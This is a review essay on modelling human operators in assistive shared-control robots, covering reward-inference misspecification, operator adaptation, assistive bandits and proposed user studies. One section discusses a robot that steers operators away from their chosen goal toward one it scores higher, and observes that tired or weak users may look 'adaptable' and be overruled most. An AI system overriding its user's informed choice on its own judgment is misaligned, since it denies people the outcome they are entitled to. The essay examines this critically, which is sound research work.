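Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the same problem without experiments and reached much more pessimistic conclusions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they assume that the robot has unlimited data and so knows the operator's whole policy. The inferred reward function meets their weaker standard for success if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, and their stronger standard if it ranks every possible policy in the same order.

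The perfectly rational model provably tolerates no error at all. The noisy-rational model does much better by the weaker standard. The robot will find the best behaviour as long as the operator gives the best command more often than any other in every state, whatever pattern the remaining errors follow. An operator who pushes the correct way 50% of the time, veers left 40% of the time and veers right 10% of the time meets this condition. The skewed joystick doesn't meet it, because it sends 60% of pushes toward the wrong cup.

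The noisy-rational model can still meet the stronger standard if its β is wrong, but not if anything else is. The robot would correctly identify the first choice of the operator who veers left, but it could be wrong about their second choice, which matters when the first is empty.

Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β could do great damage, but it is harmless here because the robot has more data. When the robot has the whole policy to learn from, a wrong β only multiplies every reward by the same factor. When it has only five commands, β determines how much weight it gives them.

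Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these pass-or-fail standards with a distance between reward functions. They first remove everything from each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies, then rescale what is left to a standard length. The distance is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert$$

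where $s(R)$ is the reduced and rescaled reward function. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The distance also limits how much a person could lose, as a share of the gap between their best and worst outcomes, if the robot followed the wrong reward function.

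By this measure, none of the usual noisy models is safe against small errors. Suppose one operator values cup A at 10.01 and cup B at 10, and another values them the other way round. With β = 1, the first pushes toward A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A robot whose model is wrong by half a percentage point can mistake one operator for the other. This error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the squared distance between the two sets of values is 0.0002, but it is the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, because the two operators rank the cups in opposite orders.

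An operator who is nearly indifferent between two cups would hardly mind getting the wrong one. But almost random commands can also come from someone with a severe tremor, who may care a great deal. If β is 0.01 for that person, a difference in value of 1 produces the same 50.25%. The pessimistic measure is therefore more relevant for the people who most need help.

### Reward functions that look the same

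Skalse and Abate's most striking results are about small mistakes in the robot's assumptions about impatience and about the machine. Suppose a robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and an operator can move a plate to the table directly or by way of the sink. Any reward function can be changed by adding 180 to the reward for reaching the sink and subtracting 200 from the reward for the next move to the table. Since 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0, the changes cancel out and the robot can't tell the new reward function from the old one. With a discount factor of 0.89, the route by the sink gains 2, which reverses the preference if the direct route was better by 1.

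With larger additions, a smaller mistake about the discount factor would have the same effect, so Skalse and Abate can prove that no error in it is small enough to be safe.

They prove the same result for the robot's beliefs about how the machine moves. Suppose a loose joystick makes the arm drift, so that a push to the right moves it straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, including the diagonals. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. Both give the same values with opposite signs for moves to the left. A robot that believes the joystick is loose cannot tell the two reward functions apart. If the joystick is actually tight, pushing right is better under the first function and pushing left is better under the second.

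This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the divergence. Both results hold, because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues, second theorem | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Only one fits the data best | Usually all of them, including many that fit equally well |
| Human behaviour | Strongly log-concave | Any, including the standard noisy models |
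| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Kind of guarantee | Average over recorded data | Every case, so one counterexample is enough |

Skalse and Abate criticise the choices in the middle column. They point out that several reward functions nearly always fit equally well, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity is typical of people. Hong and colleagues concede that they assumed a single best reward function to keep the analysis simple, and warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions didn't hold could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

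Skalse and Abate's counterexamples, however, involve strange preferences. Few people would gain 180 from reaching the sink and lose 200 on the way to the table, or care whether the arm drifts diagonally. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might remove some of the problems, as long as the true one isn't excluded too. They note in their 2022 paper that the result about discounting no longer applies if only a single step can earn a reward. A robot choosing between three cups, with a reward only for reaching the right one, comes close to that case. A robot learning how somebody likes to be fed must estimate many weights, so more combinations of them could cancel out.

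### New settings

Both sides agree on the third problem, which is that a robot can behave badly when it uses a learned reward in a new setting. Hong and colleagues did not try to limit how badly, because some settings would magnify even a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a perfectly correct human model doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the surroundings respond differently. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and although the choice between them doesn't matter where the robot learned, they may call for different actions elsewhere.

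In Skalse and Abate's 2022 analysis, moving the starting position is harmless, so a robot that learned with the gripper on the left of the table can begin on the right. But changing how the arm responds to commands, or how far ahead the robot plans, can lead it to wrong conclusions about what the operator wants.

A proof by Chan and colleagues shows why imitation doesn't solve this. Suppose an operator can always get a drink worth θ by pressing one button, while another button causes a spill worth −1. A rational operator presses the first button whatever θ is. In a new kitchen, the first button does nothing, and the second brings the drink 40% of the time and causes a spill 60% of the time. Pressing the second button is then worth −0.2 on average if θ is 1 and +0.2 if θ is 2. A robot that had learned θ from a noisy operator's slips could work out whether to press it, but one that had only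 copied the rational operator could not.

### Learning the model instead of assuming it

More recent work has generally taken the pessimistic results seriously. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour as highly brittle when the human model is wrong. It cites Skalse and Abate for this, and also Hong and colleagues, although the latter's own conclusion was hopeful. The paper also reviews earlier studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate a person's β, their beliefs about what their actions do, or their skill. Aiming at named cups revealed the joystick's skew in a similar way, without any theory of its cause. But a model learned this way must still hold for the next task, and Skalse and Abate's proofs apply to learned models as well as assumed ones.

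A more elaborate model can also be a disadvantage if the operator doesn't have the bias it was built to handle, as Tung and colleagues' 2026 simulations of prospect theory showed.

### An experiment that could settle it

A proof can show that a disastrous case exists, and a simulation can show that it is rare among simulated people, but finding out how often it happens to real operators would require a study of them. The participants would need to include people with tremor, spinal cord injuries and other impairments, using their own input devices.

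In a first session with assigned targets and preferences, the researchers would fit several human models to each person's commands, including noisy rationality with β = 1, noisy rationality with β fitted to that person, and a record of how often the person's commands go wrong in each direction. They would use other commands from the same session to measure how far each model was from that person's behaviour. They would then make the best model worse in small steps, for example by changing its assumed joystick skew by 5, 10 and 20 degrees.

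In a second session, they would measure each cost separately:

- **Reward estimate.** The robot infers a new set of assigned preferences from the same recorded commands with every model. The researchers calculate how much reward it would lose by acting on each answer.
- **Help now.** Each participant reaches for objects with every model in turn, in random order. They also do it with no help, and with a robot that helps but never updates its starting probabilities. The last condition would test whether a wrong model really is worse than no inference.
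- **New setting.** The researchers change the layout of the table and the way the arm responds, then have the robot finish the task alone. Participants judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

If all three harms grew gradually with the model's error for nearly all operators, Hong and colleagues would be right for practical purposes. If a 5-degree error ruined the inference for some operators, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a real danger. The robot's current help might also get worse gradually while its behaviour in the new setting collapsed, which would fit both theories.

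The study would have to be large, because an average can look good despite very bad results for a few users. It would need 59 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of users. Jain's larger study had six people with impairments.

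## Whether people change once the robot starts helping

A robot that accurately models how its operator steers alone can still misinterpret their input once it starts helping. Its help changes how the arm moves, the operator reacts to the new motion, and the robot treats that reaction as evidence of what the operator wants. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, point out that shared-control systems typically assume people give the same input whether or not the robot is helping. They call this the stationarity assumption.

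Javdani and colleagues' robot avoids part of the problem because it ignores the arm's motion when it infers the goal. But the operator watches that motion and responds to it, so the motion still influences the commands that the robot uses as evidence.

### A correction that looks like a new goal

Suppose there is a cup on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, and the operator wants the middle one. From recordings of unassisted steering, the robot has learned how often people push each way:

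| Cup wanted | Push left | Push straight ahead | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Middle | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The robot gives the left cup a probability of 60%, the middle one 30% and the right one 10%, so it pulls the arm left. The operator pushes hard to the right to cancel the pull. In the recordings, people who wanted the middle cup rarely pushed hard to the right because nothing was pulling them off course. The robot therefore raises the probability of the right cup to 70%, and to 96% if it reads the same push again before the arm has changed direction.

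Now the robot pulls the arm right, and the operator pushes left. After two readings of that push, the probabilities are 54% for the left cup, 37% for the middle and 9% for the right, which is close to where they started. If the pattern repeated, the arm would have to swing both ways three times before the middle cup became the most likely.

A robot that accounted for its own pull would do better. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to an operator who wants the middle cup pushing right while the arm pulls left. The first push to the right then raises the probability that the operator wants the middle cup to 73%. But operators who want the right cup also push right, so further pushes barely help distinguish the two. To tell which cup the operator wants, the robot has to stop pulling and see whether the operator stops pushing.

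Operators who change their minds face a related problem. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) use control theory to analyze the assistance as a dynamical system with its own state. Because the robot adds up evidence, the effort needed to change goals grows with the operator's past input. With the figures in the table, someone who has pushed left 20 times must push right 20 times to make the left and right cups equally likely again. Aronson and Short propose a damping term to limit this build-up, but they did not test it with people.

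### Operators who adapt on purpose

Their user studies suggest that people adapt deliberately. In a computer game, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. They steered alone, shared control equally with an assistance program, or let the program steer and use their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted.

With equal sharing, 11 people said they aimed for clusters of bubbles, and many left the fine steering to the program. When the program did all the steering, 10 described pressing keys at random and 8 described giving very little input. The program still treated the random presses as evidence of a goal. The recorded key presses support these accounts, since how much people changed direction differed significantly between all three conditions.

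In a second study, 30 people in a public walkway used a robot arm to pick up cups of sweets. The assistance was deliberately misleading and pulled the arm toward three points around the cups. People succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Aronson and Short argue that this would be impossible without adapting to the pull. That seems too strong, because someone who just steers back toward the cup whenever the arm drifts might also succeed sometimes. Success rose slightly with practice (p < 0.03), but it might have done so without the misleading pull. The bubble game is better evidence of adaptation, because the same people changed how they steered when the assistance changed.

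### Guiding the operator to another goal

If people adapt to a robot, the robot can try to influence what they do. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot for operators who may choose a poor goal, such as a bottle that is too heavy when a lighter one is beside it. The robot tries to guide the operator toward the better goal but accepts their choice if they insist.

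The robot's model of the operator includes a number, α, called adaptability. When the operator can see that the robot is pursuing a different goal, they switch to it with probability α and otherwise keep their own. If the robot's latest movement fits both goals, the operator can't tell which one it is pursuing, so the model assigns a lower probability to a switch.

The robot assigns a probability to each of five values of α from 0 to 1 and updates these probabilities from the operator's commands. If all five start out equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. Once the robot has clearly headed for the other bottle and the operator has clearly refused to follow, the estimate falls to 0.25. After a second refusal, it falls to 0.17.

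In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 to the robot and the other 10, and each step of visible disagreement subtracted 0.32. If the robot insisted until the operator switched, an operator with an α of 0.75 would take 1.3 steps on average, and the robot would lose 0.43, which is less than the 1 it would gain from the better bottle. With an α of 0.25, the operator would take four steps on average and the robot would lose 1.28, so it would do better to give way.

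Fifty-one people each used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table three times. Each person first chose which bottle to pick up, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. One group worked with the adaptive robot, one with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and one with a robot that always went for the better bottle.

Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 ended up at the other bottle at least once, and nine did so in the final trial. Only two of the 17 people with the robot that followed them changed goals. Team performance was therefore significantly higher with the adaptive robot (p = 0.001), and higher still with the robot that ignored people (p < 0.001). But the score only measures how often the arm reached the bottle the person had not chosen, so the study shows that a robot can change what people do without showing that the change made them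 better off.

People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), rating their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed people's inputs, though with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers told the adaptive and following groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report warning the group whose robot ignored them, which could explain some of that group's lower trust.

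### Correcting a mistake or overriding a choice

The case for guiding people is that they usually care more about the result than the movement. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the examples of a user choosing an unstable grasp or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one. That user presumably doesn't want to drop or crush anything, and the robot may have better information about an object's weight or location. If the robot helped with the bad grasp, it would follow the user's command but work against their intent. An operator who really wants the left bottle can still keep pushing toward it.

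The case against overruling people is that the goal the robot scores higher, like the standards built into trained policies, may not be what the operator wants. Someone may want the left bottle because it contains their medicine, which the robot's scores of 10 and 11 don't reflect. Insisting on a goal also takes strength, and the robot's estimate of α rises when a person stops resisting, whether they are persuaded, tired or too weak to hold the stick. People with the most severe impairments could therefore look the most adaptable and be overruled most often.

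Even an operator who insists on one bottle doesn't always get it. In the researchers' simulations, an operator who never adapted sometimes began by moving straight ahead. By the time the robot inferred that the operator would not switch, the arm was so close to the other bottle that the robot kept going to it.

The experiment can't settle the argument because neither bottle was a worse choice, so the participants had made no mistake. Many of them probably didn't mind which bottle went first. Guidance is easier to defend when the robot steers someone away from a poor way of reaching their goal, such as a grasp that will slip, than when it steers them away from the goal itself. It would also help if the robot explained why it was intervening, since someone who knows that the bottle is heavy and still reaches for it is making an informed choice.

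### Showing people what the robot has inferred

A display can at least show the operator which goal the robot is pursuing. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested how such a display changes people's commands. Twenty-five people online watched an animated robot arm start to move, then chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm with a gamepad. In half of the trials, a screen showed the probability the robot assigned to each goal.

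People gave significantly less input in both studies when they could see these probabilities (p < 0.005). Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people intervene more when the display shows the wrong goal and let go when it shows the right one. The second claim fits the results well, but the tests they report compare only total input. They did not separately test whether people intervene more when the robot is wrong.

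They then changed the robot's human model. The old model is noisily rational and gives each command $a$ this cost for an operator who wants goal θ:

$$Q(s,a,\theta) = \text{dist}(s+a,\theta) - \text{dist}(s,\theta) + \lVert a\rVert$$

The first two terms measure how much further from the goal the command would take the arm, and the last is the operator's effort. The new model multiplies the effort by $b(\theta)$, the probability the display shows for that goal. It therefore penalizes effort more when the robot already has the right goal than when it has the wrong one.

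Suppose a fork and a spoon lie in opposite directions, the display shows a 90% probability for the fork, and β is 1. The operator then pushes one unit toward the spoon. The old model raises the spoon's probability from 10% to 45%. The new model raises it to 65%, because someone who wanted the fork would have had no reason to make the effort. A push toward the fork counts for less than it did under the old model.

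Inaction should also be informative, since an operator who sees the right goal on the screen has little reason to push. But the simplified update formula that Hoegerman and colleagues use gives inaction a cost of zero for every goal, so the probabilities don't change. The robot instead responds to inaction through the arbitration, gradually taking more control while the operator isn't pushing.

Twelve people used the new system for three kitchen tasks. They gave significantly fewer inputs with it in each task (p < 0.001), and rated it better than the old system with or without the display. Some of this may be due to the new arbitration rule, which gives the robot more control whenever people let go, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the human model.

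The new model also depends on people reading the display and being able to respond. If someone's hand slips away from the displayed goal, the model gives the slip more weight than before. If someone is too tired to object, the robot takes more control.

### Operators who are still learning

People may also change because they are finding out what they want. Someone with a new feeding arm may not know whether they prefer a cup or a straw until they have tried both several times. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A person repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at random, at rates the person doesn't know. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, but the robot decides which one to carry out. The robot sees the requests but not the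 rewards, which only the person sees.

If the person already knows what they want and requests the best option more often than any other, the robot can simply carry out whichever option the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total expected loss then stays finite, however long this continues. With two options and 60% of requests for the better one, their upper bound on this loss is about 50 times the difference in value between the options.

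The same rule can fail permanently with an operator who is still learning which grip works better. Suppose a familiar grip works half the time and a new one works 80% of the time, but the new grip slips the first time the operator tries it. If they always request whatever has worked best so far, they return to the familiar grip. A robot that treats their requests as noisy choices becomes increasingly certain that they prefer the familiar grip, and neither of them may ever try the new one again.

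Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person most often requests the option with the best results so far. The robot tries every option at scheduled times, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise carries out the most common request. The average loss per round then shrinks to zero. In practice, the robot would occasionally have to use a grip the operator had not asked for.

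A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure will keep returning to bad options. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last attempt worked, so it can learn as well as if it had seen the rewards.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained a robot for each kind of learner and then paired it with others. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

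| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes a person who usually picks the best so far | Robot assumes a person who already knows the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats successes, switches after failures | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
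| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |

When the robot ignored the person's learning, its help was worse than no help for three of the four learners. A roughly correct model of learning was often enough, but not always. When the robot expected someone who switched after failures and the person instead picked whichever option had done best so far, they lost 0.60.

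All of these people were simulated, and only what they had learned carried over from one round to the next. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired real people with software agents on bandit tasks. An agent that performed slightly better than a person could greatly improve that person's performance, while one that performed equally well could make it much worse. A helper's skill therefore doesn't predict how well the pair will do.

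In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended the theory to tasks where each action affects the next situation. Their robot watches a learner without helping. If the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero, the robot can identify the best action. In a task with a single repeated choice, the robot can assume that the learner's latest choice is the best one, and its total loss will exceed the learner's by at most 1.

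But under that assumption, no algorithm can reliably learn how strongly the person prefers one option to another, just as a perfectly rational operator's commands didn't reveal how much the operator wanted a drink.

The robot can learn the strength of a preference if the person's choices approach the noisy-rational model. It counts the choices and uses the model's formula to estimate the difference in reward. Suppose β is 1 and a person divides their first 20 choices evenly between the cup and the straw, then chooses the cup 75% of the time. The true difference in reward is ln 3, or 1.10. After 100 choices, the robot would typically have seen 70 for the cup and 30 for the straw and would estimate 0.85. After 1,000 choices, it would typically estimate 1.07.

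This works only if the robot knows β and the person has tried every option, and the guarantee weakens when the person rarely chooses some options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what a robot could gain by acting as well as watching, so their guarantees don't cover shared control, where the robot's help affects what the operator can learn.

### Workload and the sense of control

How people feel about the help can influence how they steer. Some people who disliked hindsight optimization pushed against it even though it made them faster. Researchers therefore increasingly measure workload and sense of control as well as success.

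*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) tested shared control with people who had limited use of their arms. All of them completed the trials, and they reported low physical demands and little time pressure. They preferred partial automation to full automation or manual control. But learning to use the control system and its smart glasses was mentally tiring, which probably affected how they judged the system.

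*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar early drawback. Thirty people steered a pair of robot arms in three groups of ten. One group had no help, and another had help that responded to the geometry of the task. In the third, the robot took over one arm when a person's face, heartbeat and movements suggested sustained distress. On the first and easiest task, average mental workload was 4.3 out of 10 without help, 5.9 with task-based help and 6.2 with distress-based help. Many people concentrated so hard on the task that they missed the on-screen messages about the robot taking over, which led to minor conflicts over control.

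People with distress-based help nevertheless felt most in control, with an average rating of 7.4, compared with 6.5 for task-based help and 5.8 for no help. But they completed the least of the hardest task, averaging 40%, compared with 57% for task-based help and 53% for no help. The groups were small, and Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. Their system also identified people's emotional states correctly only 26% of the time, so recognising distress may not be what made people feel in control.

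### Following operators over weeks

Almost all of these studies lasted a single session, so they mostly recorded people's first reactions to the robot. A study lasting several weeks could show whether the early workload fades and whether a human model fitted on the first day still predicts commands on the twentieth. Researchers could measure adaptation directly by switching the help off for a second or two at random moments. An operator who has learned to cancel a pull to the left will briefly veer right when the pull disappears.

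Regular sessions without help would show what the operator is learning. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (2018) warns that too much help can keep people from using their own valid strategies and, in rehabilitation, undermine the benefit of training. An operator's assisted performance could improve for a month while their unassisted steering got worse. If the operator had a progressive disease, the researchers would need a comparison group to tell the effect of the help from that of the disease.

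The robot may also change. The system in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) updates its assistance after each interaction, so better results could come from the robot, the operator or both. Giving some participants a robot whose assistance stays fixed would help separate these effects.

Researchers would also need to ask why people stop resisting. After each disagreement, the operator could say whether the robot had changed their mind, tired them out or moved somewhere they didn't want it to go. Asking again a week later would show whether they still agreed with the choices they had accepted. Researchers would need to score workload, sense of control and success separately at every session, because an average could hide the fact that an operator succeeds more often but no longer feels in control of the arm.
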